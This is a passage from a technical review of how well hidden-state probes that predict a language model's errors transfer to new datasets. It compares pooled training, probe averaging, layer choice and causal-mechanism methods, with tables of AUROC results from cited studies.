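Jafar and colleagues ran a similar comparison with counts of words and word pairs, using leave-one-dataset-out tests:

| AUROC on the left-out dataset | Medicine | Reading comprehension |
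|---|---|---|
| Probe on all 2,560 coordinates | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.582 | 0.547 |
| Prompt length | 0.520 | 0.516 |

In reading comprehension, the probe clearly used information that these text features miss. In medicine, it beat the word counts by only 0.045 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.109), so the test doesn't show that the probe used anything beyond the wording. The text classifier beat it on two datasets of patients' questions, AskD-English (0.637 against 0.577) and HealthCareMagic (0.566 against 0.444). Jafar and colleagues suggest that probes with many coordinates and few training questions can come to rely on the topics and register of particular datasets, though they didn't test that explanation separately.

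### Question difficulty or the model's own knowledge

Some questions are hard for nearly every model. A probe can do well by recognizing them, even if the hidden state contains no information about what the probed model knows. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by predicting one model's errors from another model's hidden states.

They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with three factual datasets and two math datasets. For each model, they trained a self-probe on its own hidden states at the last token of the question. They also trained outside probes to predict the same model's errors from the other two models' hidden states, or from those of a text-embedding model. If the self-probe predicts more accurately than the outside probes, the model's hidden states contain information about its own success that the other models' hidden states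 lack.

On the full test sets, self-probes had little or no advantage. Gemma's self-probes led by about 0.02 on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, so its lead could come from generally better representations of the questions.

Any two models were both right or both wrong on 72% to 83% of questions, depending on the dataset. If Llama's hidden states predict whether Llama will answer correctly, they will also predict Qwen's success on most questions, which could hide a real advantage for Qwen's own probe. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes, without retraining them, on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

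| Self-probe AUROC minus best outside probe | All test questions | Questions where the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, factual | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, factual | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 |
| All three models, math | −0.025 to 0.000 | −0.060 to +0.012 |

On these disputed questions, the self-probe performed better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, and every difference was statistically significant. The advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, which would make sense if it came from the model retrieving facts from memory. On math, the self-probe had no consistent advantage at any depth.

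Self-probes have a real but small advantage on factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues also express each difference as a percentage of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and 1. These percentages imply that self-probes scored roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on all factual questions but only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed ones. Disputed questions tend to be borderline cases that are hard to predict, and the scores are averages over layers, including weak early ones. Even so, a large part of a self-probe's usual score seems to come from question difficulty that the models share.

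A probe that recognized hard questions of every kind would still work well on new datasets, but different things make different questions hard. An obscure name makes a trivia question harder, for example, but hardly matters in a math word problem, so a probe that has learned to recognize obscure names won't help there. The failure of trivia-trained probes on GSM8K fits this explanation, although Ashuach and colleagues trained and tested within each dataset and so didn't measure transfer.

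Their results also make it less certain why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes transferred better than text embeddings. The advantage could come from information in the model about its own abilities, or just from a better general measure of difficulty. Testing a peer model's probe on the same new datasets would help distinguish these explanations.

### Error rates, grading rules and tasks

A change in the error rate alone doesn't have to hurt a probe's ranking. If right and wrong answers each still look as they did in the old data, AUROC stays the same. But the predicted probabilities will be off, and a cutoff chosen on the old data may be badly placed.

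A probe can rank questions well on a new dataset but still classify them poorly because its cutoff is wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on trivia and tested it on simple arithmetic. Its AUROC was 0.835, but its accuracy was 52.0% with a cutoff chosen on the training data. A probe trained on arithmetic reached 94.3%. This kind of failure can happen when the scores shift, whether because of a new error rate or something else about the questions, and recalibrating on target data can often correct it.

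A new grading rule changes which answers the probe should rank as wrong. To measure the effect, Jafar and colleagues trained reading-comprehension probes on labels based on the usual word-overlap threshold of 0.50, then regraded the same 650 test answers without retraining the probes.

| Rule for counting an error | Errors among 650 answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap below 0.25 | 133 | 0.732 |
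| Word overlap below 0.50 | 180 | 0.763 |
| Word overlap below 0.75 | 236 | 0.727 |
| No exact match | 274 | 0.709 |

The probes did best when tested with the grading rule used in their training. Requiring an exact match lowered the AUROC by 0.054, about as much as the average loss of 0.051 when a probe trained on one reading-comprehension dataset was tested on another. So when two datasets use different graders, a probe's apparent failure to transfer may come partly from the difference in labeling.

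Changing the task can change many things at once, which makes it harder to isolate the cause of a failure such as the near-chance transfer between medicine and reading comprehension. Indirect evidence suggests that the kind of reasoning matters too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes across 600 ordered pairs of tasks and found that they transferred better between arithmetic tasks than between arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning. Transfer still beat a control in nearly every pair, by an average of 0.145 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.123 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), the correctness directions for factual, domain-specific and calibration tasks were nearly perpendicular.

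The new data may also contain less information about the outcome, so that no probe could match the old score. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, where the best possible score can be calculated. After a change in the data, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best possible R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe covered about as much of the headroom as before (82%, compared with 78%). Nobody knows the best possible score for predicting a language model's errors, so researchers usually substitute the score of a probe trained on the new domain, which is an imperfect estimate.

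### Can the distance between datasets predict the loss?

If probes fail because datasets differ, it would be useful to measure the difference before collecting any labels. Jafar and colleagues tried this with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of how far apart two sets of vectors are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random examples from one dataset, y and y′ are random examples from the other, and E is an average. The kernel k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. If examples are about as similar across the two datasets as within them, the result is close to 0.

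Across the nine medical datasets, this distance didn't reliably predict the target drop (r = 0.25, p = 0.515). A rank correlation was slightly higher, at 0.35, but also not significant (p = 0.356). Nine datasets are too few to tell whether the distance and the drop are related, since the standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.25 would run from about −0.50 to 0.78.

We might also expect a weak relationship because the distance depends only on the inputs, while transfer depends on how the inputs relate to errors. Two datasets on very different topics may be far apart, but if the topics differ along directions that the probe ignores, its ranking won't change. If two datasets had identical hidden states but opposite labels, the distance between them would be 0, and a perfect probe for one would have an AUROC of 0 on the other.

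## Does training on several datasets help?

Training on several datasets usually helps a probe on a new dataset of the same kind. In the most controlled experiment on pre-generation probes, training on several datasets raised the average AUROC by 0.069 on medical questions and by 0.054 on reading comprehension. It didn't help when the new dataset involved a different kind of task. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from variety, because pooling datasets also gives the probe more training examples.

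### Why a mixture should help

A probe trained on one dataset can't separate a general sign of error from a cue that only works in that dataset. Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates. The first holds a signal that goes with right answers everywhere. The second tracks prompt length, and longer prompts go with right answers in dataset A but with wrong answers in dataset B. The difference-of-means directions, which point from the average wrong answer to the average right one, might then be:

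w_A = (2, 4)

w_B = (2, −3)

If the two datasets have the same size and error rate, pooling them gives the average of these directions, (2, 0.5). The shared signal keeps its full strength, and the length cue nearly disappears.

We can now test all three probes on two new datasets, C and D. In both, right answers are 2 higher than wrong answers on the shared signal. Longer prompts go with wrong answers in C (a difference of −2) and with right answers in D (a difference of 2). The table shows the average score of right answers minus that of wrong answers. For A's probe on C, this is (2·2 + 4·(−2)) / √20 = −0.89, so the probe tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

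| Training data | Gap on dataset C | Gap on dataset D |
|---|---|---|
| A only | −0.89 | 2.68 |
| B only | 2.77 | −0.55 |
| A and B | 1.46 | 2.43 |

The mixed probe gets the order right on both new datasets. On each dataset, one of the single-source probes does better, but a developer without labels can't tell which one.

Averaging also helps when the misleading cues are unrelated rather than opposite. If each of K datasets has its own unrelated cue of equal strength, averaging divides each cue by K, and their combined magnitude is 1/√K that of a single cue. Four datasets would halve the misleading part of the direction and leave the shared part unchanged. But mixing only works if the datasets share a signal. If the first coordinate were 0 in both A and B, the average would be (0, 0.5), which is just what remains of the length cue.

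### The idea's history

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a separate classifier to recognize when a question-answering model would be wrong, so that the system could decline to answer. Training the classifier on examples of the model's behavior on a second dataset helped, even when the test questions came from a third. The classifier used the model's confidence scores, so this is only indirect evidence about probes.

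*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to hidden states. Its probes were trained to detect unsupported claims in news summaries, in replies based on a given fact and in restaurant descriptions written from a list of attributes. They worked well on the task they were trained on but poorly on the others, and training on two of the tasks didn't fix this. The researchers suggested that each probe might be learning quirks of its own task, in which case training on a mixture of many tasks could bring out a consistent signal, but they added that there might be no such signal. The probes use hidden states from the response itself, so they are answer-conditioned.

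Two papers from 2024 used far more data. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues studied probes on the query alone, across 15 kinds of text-generation task and more than 700 datasets. The average accuracy was about 84%, but this figure doesn't show how much the variety of data contributed.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether one linear boundary can separate correct from incorrect outputs on every task, using answer-conditioned probes trained on more than 40 datasets. The difference-of-means probe beat two baseline methods on seven of eight test datasets whose tasks were absent from training. This is the best support so far for the 2023 conjecture, but it doesn't show whether the same approach works before the model answers.

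### Pooled training before the answer

In their leave-one-dataset-out tests, Jafar and colleagues trained each medical probe on eight datasets and each reading-comprehension probe on four. They chose the strength of the L2 penalty using the average validation AUROC across those training datasets, with each dataset weighted equally.

| Training data | Medicine, AUROC | Reading comprehension, AUROC |
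|---|---|---|
| One other dataset, average | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other datasets in the group | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| The target dataset itself | 0.637 | 0.759 |

Pooling the datasets brought the average score close to that of the target-trained reference in both groups. In medicine, the reference led by only 0.009 (95% interval −0.054 to 0.077). The medical reference scored slightly higher here than its 0.624 average in the one-source tests because the researchers tuned its penalty differently.

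The close result in medicine depends heavily on one dataset, iCliniq, where the pooled probe scored 0.833 and the target-trained reference 0.479, but the test set has only 8 errors. Without iCliniq, the pooled probe averages 0.601 and the reference 0.656. The pooled probe was also clearly worse on two datasets where training on the target's own data works well. It scored 0.681 on MedQuAD, compared with 0.837 for a probe trained on that dataset in the one-source tests, and 0.770 on AfriMed-QA, compared with 0.846.

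The results are similar for average precision. On medical questions, the pooled probes averaged 0.375 and the probes trained on the target dataset averaged 0.412, with chance at about 0.27. In reading comprehension, the pooled probes scored slightly higher, at 0.552 against 0.542. So a developer who can label a few hundred questions from a new medical source may still get a better probe by training on them, while in reading comprehension the pooled probe seems to be just as good.

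As in the two-coordinate example, pooling protects against a bad source but can lose to a good one. This table compares the pooled probes with the best and worst one-source transfers in each group:

| Target dataset | One-source probe | Pooled probe |
|---|---|---|
| AfriMed-QA | 0.808, from MedQuAD (best medical transfer) | 0.770 |
| HealthCareMagic | 0.378, from OpenMedQA (worst medical transfer) | 0.444 |
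| SearchQA | 0.834, from TriviaQA (best in reading comprehension) | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA | 0.526, from SQuAD (worst in reading comprehension) | 0.647 |

We should expect some of this pattern by chance, since noise tends to make the best of 72 scores look too good and the worst look too bad. But the practical advice is the same, because nobody can pick the best source without labels from the target.

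Pooling also failed to produce a useful probe for some medical datasets. The AUROC was below chance on HealthCareMagic (0.444) and MedRedQA (0.436), though both test sets have few errors. Eight medical question datasets were evidently not enough to make a probe reliable on every new source of medical questions. Using fewer features after pooling raised the averages further.

### Joint training with an answer in the prompt

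Cho and colleagues found much larger gains with probes that used only the five directions that varied most closely with the labels. These probes had access to the model's answer, so the result is indirect evidence about probes that predict behavior before the model answers.

They first trained on TruthfulQA alone and tested on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to fact-check). They then trained on three of the four datasets at a time and tested on the fourth. The first two columns of numbers below are their averages over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. The last column averages their results on those three datasets for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Those probes used eight directions instead of five, so their results are only an approximate ceiling.

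| Model | TruthfulQA only | Three other datasets | Target dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.704 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |

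Joint training helped all five larger models. For the two Qwen models, the jointly trained probes scored within 0.05 of probes trained on the target, but for Mistral and the two Llama models they fell short by 0.10 to 0.14. Mistral had the largest gain, 0.412, partly because its TruthfulQA probe started well below chance.

The three GPT-2 models gained between 0.003 and 0.052. Their hidden states contain some information about correctness in each dataset, especially FEVER, but training on the mixture didn't produce a direction that transferred. The reason may be their small size or their lack of instruction tuning. The experiment can't separate the two, because every model below 1 billion parameters in this comparison is a base model and every larger one is instruction-tuned.

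Even the small GPT-2 gains are uncertain, because the paper's appendix lists single-source results for each target dataset, and their averages don't match the ones above. The appendix figures average 0.558 for both GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, which would leave no real gain from joint training. For Qwen2 1.5B, the single-source average would be 0.647, and the gain would shrink from 0.316 to about 0.20. Joint training still helps the larger models with either set of figures, but the exact size of the improvement is unclear.

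Cho and colleagues excluded HaluEval, where the TruthfulQA probes did worst, from these averages because its items have a very different structure. The averages therefore measure transfer among fairly similar datasets, and they don't show whether training on a mixture of datasets would have fixed the probes' failure on HaluEval.

### Variety or more examples?

Jafar and colleagues trained their pooled medical probes on about 2,600 questions and each single-source probe on about 325. A probe trained on 2,600 questions from one dataset might have transferred just as well. Cho and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, since three datasets supply roughly three times as many examples as one.

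The best evidence on sample size comes from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who found that training on about 2,560 TriviaQA questions worked as well as training on the full set. They averaged results over ten runs at each size. Probes for larger models needed fewer questions. Transfer to simple arithmetic needed the most, which the researchers attribute to the variety of arithmetic errors.

More data of the same kind therefore stops helping fairly early, but 325 questions is well below that point. The one-source medical probes may have had too little data, especially because logistic regression fits 2,560 weights and usually needs more examples than a difference of two averages. So the number of examples could explain part of the gain from pooling.

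Variety seems to matter too. In the same study, probes trained on narrower datasets transferred worse overall than those trained on TriviaQA. A lack of examples probably doesn't explain this, because the narrower datasets had about 10,000 questions about cities, 16,000 about notable people, 9,000 about medals and 6,000 about arithmetic, while TriviaQA probes stopped improving at 2,560 questions.

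This comparison favors TriviaQA in one way, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used TriviaQA to choose each model's layer. It also concerns variety of topics within one dataset, where every question has the same format and grading rule. Training on several datasets would vary the format and grading rule too.

Research on answer-conditioned probes also supports training on varied data. Liu and colleagues found that adding more kinds of training data improved their probes in every setting they tested, while the number of examples mattered less. CH-Wang and colleagues compared training sets of the same size and found that the kind of error also matters. They trained some probes on a model's own unsupported claims and others on mismatches created by editing the source facts, then tested both on the model's own claims. The probes trained on edited examples had lower F1 scores, which balance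 missed errors against false alarms. They scored 0.83 instead of 0.94 for dialogue and 0.71 instead of 0.90 for restaurant descriptions. Adding artificial errors to a mixture may therefore help less than adding the same number of real ones.

For pre-generation probes, a comparison with four training sets would settle the question. Jafar and colleagues have in effect already run two of them:

| | About 325 questions | About 2,600 questions |
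|---|---|---|
| One dataset | Their one-source probes | Missing |
| Eight datasets | Missing | Their pooled probes |

The lower left cell could be filled from existing data by training probes on about 41 questions from each of eight datasets, repeating this with many random draws, and averaging the scores. If the average on the left-out dataset were about 0.627, variety would explain the gain, and if it were about 0.558, the number of examples would.

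The comparison would also have to hold the number of wrong answers constant. About 29% of the pooled medical training questions have wrong answers, so a random sample of 325 would contain about 93. In MedRedQA's test set, the rate is about 6%, and 325 questions at that rate would contain only about 20. A probe trained on the mixed sample could then do better just because it had more wrong answers to learn from.

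### Pooling data or averaging probes

A developer can train a separate probe on each dataset and average their directions, instead of training one probe on all the data. For difference-of-means probes, the two methods give the same result when all datasets have the same size and error rate. When error rates differ, the single probe can learn to identify which dataset an example came from.

To see why, let a_k be the share of all right answers that come from dataset k, and b_k the share of all wrong answers. Let w_k be dataset k's own difference-of-means direction, and m_k the midpoint between its average right answer and its average wrong one. The pooled direction is

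w_pooled = Σ ½ (a_k + b_k) w_k + Σ (a_k − b_k) m_k

The first sum is a weighted average of the separate directions. The second depends only on where each dataset lies, and it is zero if every dataset has the same error rate.

Suppose dataset A has 90 right answers and 10 wrong, and dataset B has 30 right and 70 wrong. A has 90 of the 120 right answers (0.75) and 10 of the 80 wrong ones (0.125), so a_A − b_A is 0.625. Likewise, a_B − b_B is −0.625. The second sum is then 0.625 (m_A − m_B), which points from B toward A. The pooled probe will give a higher score to any question that resembles dataset A, whether or not the model can answer it.

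This formula doesn't apply exactly to logistic regression, but a logistic regression probe can learn the same shortcut. Error rates vary widely across the medical datasets of Jafar and colleagues, so their pooled probes could have learned to recognize the datasets with many errors. The shortcut wouldn't help in training if wrong answers made up the same share of each dataset, or if a separate probe were trained on each dataset and the probes were then averaged.

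The researchers tried one way of combining separate probes, giving the eight medical source probes softmax weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The combination reached an average AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.627 for pooling. It did better on six of the nine datasets but much worse on MedQuAD (0.522 against 0.681). This exploratory run used different settings from the pooled probes, so it doesn't show that combining probes is better.

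Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested averaging more thoroughly, but for transfer between models, not datasets. They trained a probe on one language model and moved it to another with a rotation fitted by running 600 unlabeled sentences through both models. They then averaged the rotated difference-of-means directions from all source models outside the target model's family.

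The study covers six models from four families and four tasks: spotting harmful requests in hh-rlhf, separating unsafe prompts from safe ones in XSTest, judging answers in TruthfulQA, and telling hard problems from easy ones in MATH-500. The labels describe the prompt text rather than the model's subsequent behavior, so the results are also indirect evidence about behavior probes.

The table also includes a logistic regression trained on the pooled, rotated hidden states of the same source models. All values are median AUROCs. The single-source logistic regression figures come from 18 pairs of models from different families, so they are only roughly comparable with the other columns.

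| Task | Difference of means, one source | Difference of means, averaged | Logistic regression, one source | Logistic regression, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.979 | 0.982 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| XSTest | 0.967 | 0.976 | 0.891 | 0.922 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.802 | 0.847 |
| MATH-500 | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.699 | 0.741 |

Averaging improved on a typical single source for every target model on three of the tasks and for five of the six on XSTest. The median gains were small, between 0.004 and 0.018. Averaged probes beat pooled logistic regression on every task except TruthfulQA, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of averaging because the averaged probes use difference of means instead of logistic regression. On XSTest and MATH-500, difference of means was already well ahead with a single source. On those two tasks, logistic regression seems to have gained more over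 its single-source results from pooling than difference of means did from averaging.

A fair test would use the same kind of probe for both methods and measure how well it transfers between datasets on one model. Until someone runs that test, the main reasons to average are practical. A developer can add a new source without retraining the other probes, and the original data don't have to be in one place. But the gains may shrink quickly as sources are added. When Alpman and Altun added a second family of source models, AUROC rose by 0.003 to 0.011, and a third family added less than 0.004.

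### New kinds of task

Training on several datasets fails most clearly when the new task differs from everything in the training data. Jafar and colleagues trained probes on all the datasets in a group, such as medicine or reading comprehension, but transfer between those two groups stayed near chance. Similarly, the wide range of topics in TriviaQA didn't help Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predict errors on the math word problems in GSM8K.

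In the two-coordinate example, mixing removes a cue only if the cue behaves differently across the training datasets. All nine medical datasets share the same instructions, so a cue that depends on those instructions can predict the behavior in all nine and remain in the probe after mixing. Adding a tenth medical dataset probably wouldn't remove it, but adding other tasks might.

Results from answer-conditioned probes are mixed on whether training on several tasks helps. CH-Wang and colleagues found that training on two tasks wasn't enough for probes to transfer to new tasks, while Liu and colleagues trained on a much broader mixture and did see transfer. The number of tasks may explain the difference, but the studies also used different models, labels and kinds of text. For pre-generation probes, the direct test would be to train on several kinds of task, such as trivia, medical advice,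 reading comprehension and code, leaving out one whole kind at a time to test on. Leaving out a single dataset while training on others of its kind makes a probe look more general than it is.

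## Which layer and which internal signal transfer best?

Layers from about the middle of the network onward usually give the best probes on source data, but the best layer for that data can be a poor choice for a new dataset. In one study, using the best layer for arithmetic instead of the layer chosen on trivia would have raised the average AUROC on arithmetic by 0.08. Combining several layers removes the need to pick one, but there is no good evidence that it improves transfer. Probes that read a variable the model uses to compute its answer have done better under some shifts, but they require much more knowledge of the task.

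### Choosing a layer on source data

The standard method is to train a probe at each layer and keep the layer with the best cross-validated score on the source data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions for this and used three-fold cross-validation. They tried every second layer in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and every fourth layer in larger models.

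AUROC was low in the early layers and leveled off around the midpoint. The highest-scoring layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, but 22 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. When scores level off, many layers do about equally well on the source domain, so small differences determine which one scores highest. The same layers may differ much more on the target domain.

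An appendix to the paper shows how much this can reduce performance. It compares the layer chosen on TriviaQA with the layer that worked best on each target dataset. The averages over the six models are below, and they differ slightly from the main results.

| AUROC | Layer chosen on TriviaQA | Best layer for the target | Largest gain for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.842 | 0.863 | 0.051 |
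| Medals | 0.665 | 0.688 | 0.052 |
| Arithmetic | 0.837 | 0.915 | 0.144 |
| GSM8K | 0.558 | 0.620 | 0.126 |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the layer chosen on TriviaQA performs very close to the best one. That is fair for the cities and medals datasets but not for the two math datasets. The two largest math gains from using the best layer instead were both in Llama 3.3 70B, where layer 32 was best for arithmetic and GSM8K but the layer chosen on TriviaQA was 76.

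The third column overstates what a developer could achieve, because it shows the highest of 14 to 20 noisy scores, and finding that score requires target labels. Some of the best-scoring layers also look suspicious. For Ministral 8B, the best layer on GSM8K was layer 2 of 36, which is probably too early for the model to have computed much about the problem. A probe there may be using something simpler, such as the wording.

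*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* tested probes that read a finished answer, so its evidence about predicting behavior beforehand is indirect. It tested layers from 10 onward, chose one on TriviaQA validation data and kept it for HaluEval and PopQA. Its small neural-network probes worked best near the middle of all three models. The best layer also depended on the kind of probe. On Llama 3.2 3B, it was layer 14 for the neural network, 20 for logistic regression and 26 for difference of means, so the best layer from another study may not suit a different kind of probe.

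The paper's layer-by-layer transfer curves suggest that the signal is present in many layers. In the test described earlier, which limited the Gemma 2 2B probe to the leading TriviaQA directions, transfer to PopQA was significantly above chance at all 16 layers from 10 to 25 with 576 directions, at 14 layers with 256, and at only 7 with 32. The choice of layer therefore seems to matter more when the probe uses fewer directions.

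### Choosing a layer on held-out datasets

A developer with several labeled datasets could choose the layer where probes transfer best. They would run a leave-one-dataset-out test at each layer, pick the layer with the highest average score, and retrain the probe there on all the source datasets. A fair test of the retrained probe needs another dataset that wasn't used to choose the layer.

This takes little extra work once the hidden states are stored, but none of the layer studies discussed here does it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list their reliance on a single dataset as a limitation, and Jafar and colleagues used layer 17 throughout.

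The appendix of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the gain from choosing the layer on another dataset. For Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 20 was best on cities, arithmetic, medals and GSM8K, so choosing the layer on any one of these would have given the best result on the other three. This would have raised GSM8K from 0.602 to 0.678 and arithmetic from 0.833 to 0.875. For Llama 3.3 70B, choosing the layer on arithmetic would have given the full possible gain on GSM8K, 0.126.

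These are favorable cases. On Mistral 7B, the best layer was 30 for cities, 22 for arithmetic, 20 for medals and 18 for GSM8K, so it is unclear whether choosing the layer on one dataset would have helped on another. The probes did poorly on GSM8K at every layer, so the choice of layer explains only part of that failure.

### Combining layers

Instead of choosing a layer, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, let the probe learn how much to use each one. It computes a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers and applies a linear classifier to the result:

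α_ℓ = exp(w_ℓ) / Σ exp(w_k)

h̄ = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ

p = σ(v · h̄ + b)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, and the weights α_ℓ are positive and add up to 1. Training sets w_ℓ and the classifier's parameters v and b.

These probes were trained on questions in French and tested in five other languages. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and the questions came from MKQA, a set of translated search queries, and from an open-ended version of the exam benchmark Global-MMLU. One set of probes used the last token of the prompt, so its results are direct evidence about pre-generation probes. But a change of language is probably milder than most changes of dataset, because the questions still cover the same topics.

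The table shows the pre-generation results averaged over both models and both datasets. It includes a difference-of-means probe on the middle of the network, also trained in French, and a layer-weighted probe trained in the target language.

| AUROC before the answer | Learned layer weights | Middle layer, difference of means | Trained in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (training language) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
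| English | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Spanish | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Polish | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Russian | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Transfer worked well except in Japanese, the language least like French. The layer-weighted probe did better in French, but both methods averaged about 0.68 in the new languages. The two probes also learn their directions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layer weighting. Kyriakou and colleagues didn't test their own classifier on the best single layer.

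The learned weights don't seem to matter much either, since a version that gave every layer the same weight performed about as well. Neighboring layers contain much of the same information, so a linear classifier can recover the signal from many different weighted averages of them.

Kyriakou and colleagues also removed three adjacent layers at a time to see which ones the probe needed. Removing middle layers hurt transfer, while removing late layers sometimes improved it. They suggest that the probe had learned features specific to French from the late layers. If that is right, leaving out late layers could help more than learning a weight for each layer, but nobody has tested this for transfer between datasets.

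LayerMix, a method from *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026), combines predictions from different layers instead of their hidden states. It scores every layer by five-fold cross-validation, trains a separate logistic regression on each of the best five, and averages their probabilities. The chosen layers tend to be adjacent, such as layers 17 to 21 of Qwen 2.5 7B on one dataset.

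Lee and colleagues tested it on three models and three datasets, always training and testing on the same dataset. The probes read a supplied answer, so the evidence is indirect.

| Layers used | Mean AUROC on the same dataset |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.954 |

LayerMix is therefore a good way to avoid choosing a bad layer, and it matches the best layer without anyone having to identify it. But the paper's cross-dataset test uses a single layer, so there are no transfer results for LayerMix.

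Averaging layers also may not fix transfer. The difference-of-means directions from different datasets had an average absolute cosine of only 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. If the useful direction changes with the dataset, five probes trained on the same source will probably all make the same mistake. Averaging can reduce noise that differs between layers, but not the effect of a cue that all five probes learned from the source data.

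### Moving a probe to another token

A probe trained at one token position may not work at another, even on the same questions. In the test described earlier, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* trained probes at an added "True" or "False" and applied them at the last token of the answer. The probes clearly transferred only on Gemma 2 2B, and even there the neural-network probe scored 0.703, compared with 0.759 at the position it was trained on.

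One possible reason is that the training task depends on the added word. The probe had to predict whether that word fit the answer, and every answer appeared once with each word, so the answer's length or style alone couldn't reveal the label. A probe can learn to compare the word with the answer without learning anything that works when the word is missing.

The extra word seemed to help transfer between datasets when both included it. Averaged over the three models, probes trained with it on TriviaQA scored 0.711 on HaluEval and 0.634 on PopQA, compared with 0.651 and 0.589 for ordinary correct-or-incorrect probes at the end of the answer. The new probes scored higher in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. But the two kinds of probe differed in both labels and token position, so the experiment can't show which change helped. The method also can't be used before generation,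 because there is no answer yet to call true or false.

Changing who wrote the answer can hurt a probe as much as changing the token it reads. Lee and colleagues ran a small test on Qwen 2.5 7B with TruthfulQA. Probes trained on supplied answers scored 0.943 on other supplied answers, but the difference-of-means direction from those answers scored 0.477 on answers the model had written itself. That direction was almost perpendicular to the one learned from the model's own answers (cosine −0.095). None of these tests moved a probe from a finished answer to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, but the results are a good reason to train a pre-generation probe at the position where it will be used, on labels from the model's own answers.

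### Reading the variables that cause the answer

An ordinary probe can use any feature of the hidden state that correlates with correct answers, even one that plays no part in producing them. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead look for the part of the hidden state that the model uses to solve the task. They reason that a new answer is probably correct if the model reaches it by the same mechanism that produced correct answers before.

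One task asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The training questions give prices in dollars, and some of the new ones use a lira sign, which shouldn't affect the answer.

To find the mechanism, the researchers start with a causal model of the task, a short description of the steps that lead to a right answer. In a simple version for the price task, the prices and bounds determine one variable, whether the price is in range, which determines the answer.

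They then find where the language model stores the variable. They run the model on two prompts, a base and a source, and copy part of the source's hidden state into the base:

h_new = h_base + P (h_source − h_base)

P is a projection that keeps a small set of directions and ignores the rest. Distributed alignment search adjusts those directions until copying the source's values along them into the base changes the language model's answer as the causal model predicts. For example, if the base price is out of range and the source price is in range, the base answer should change from "no" to "yes".

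**Predicting errors.** For a new question, the researchers copy its value of the variable into several earlier prompts whose answers they have checked. They then measure how likely the model is to repeat the answer that it gave to the new question:

score = average probability of that answer over the altered prompts

The score can be computed for a new question without knowing the right answer. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a new price question. If four altered prompts give "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85, the score is 0.90, and the answer probably came from the usual mechanism. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the score is 0.50, and the answer is more doubtful.

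This version, called counterfactual simulation, needs the model's answer, so it isn't a pre-generation probe. A second version, value probing, trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the located directions. It treats an answer as more reliable when the hidden state lies far from the boundary between two values.

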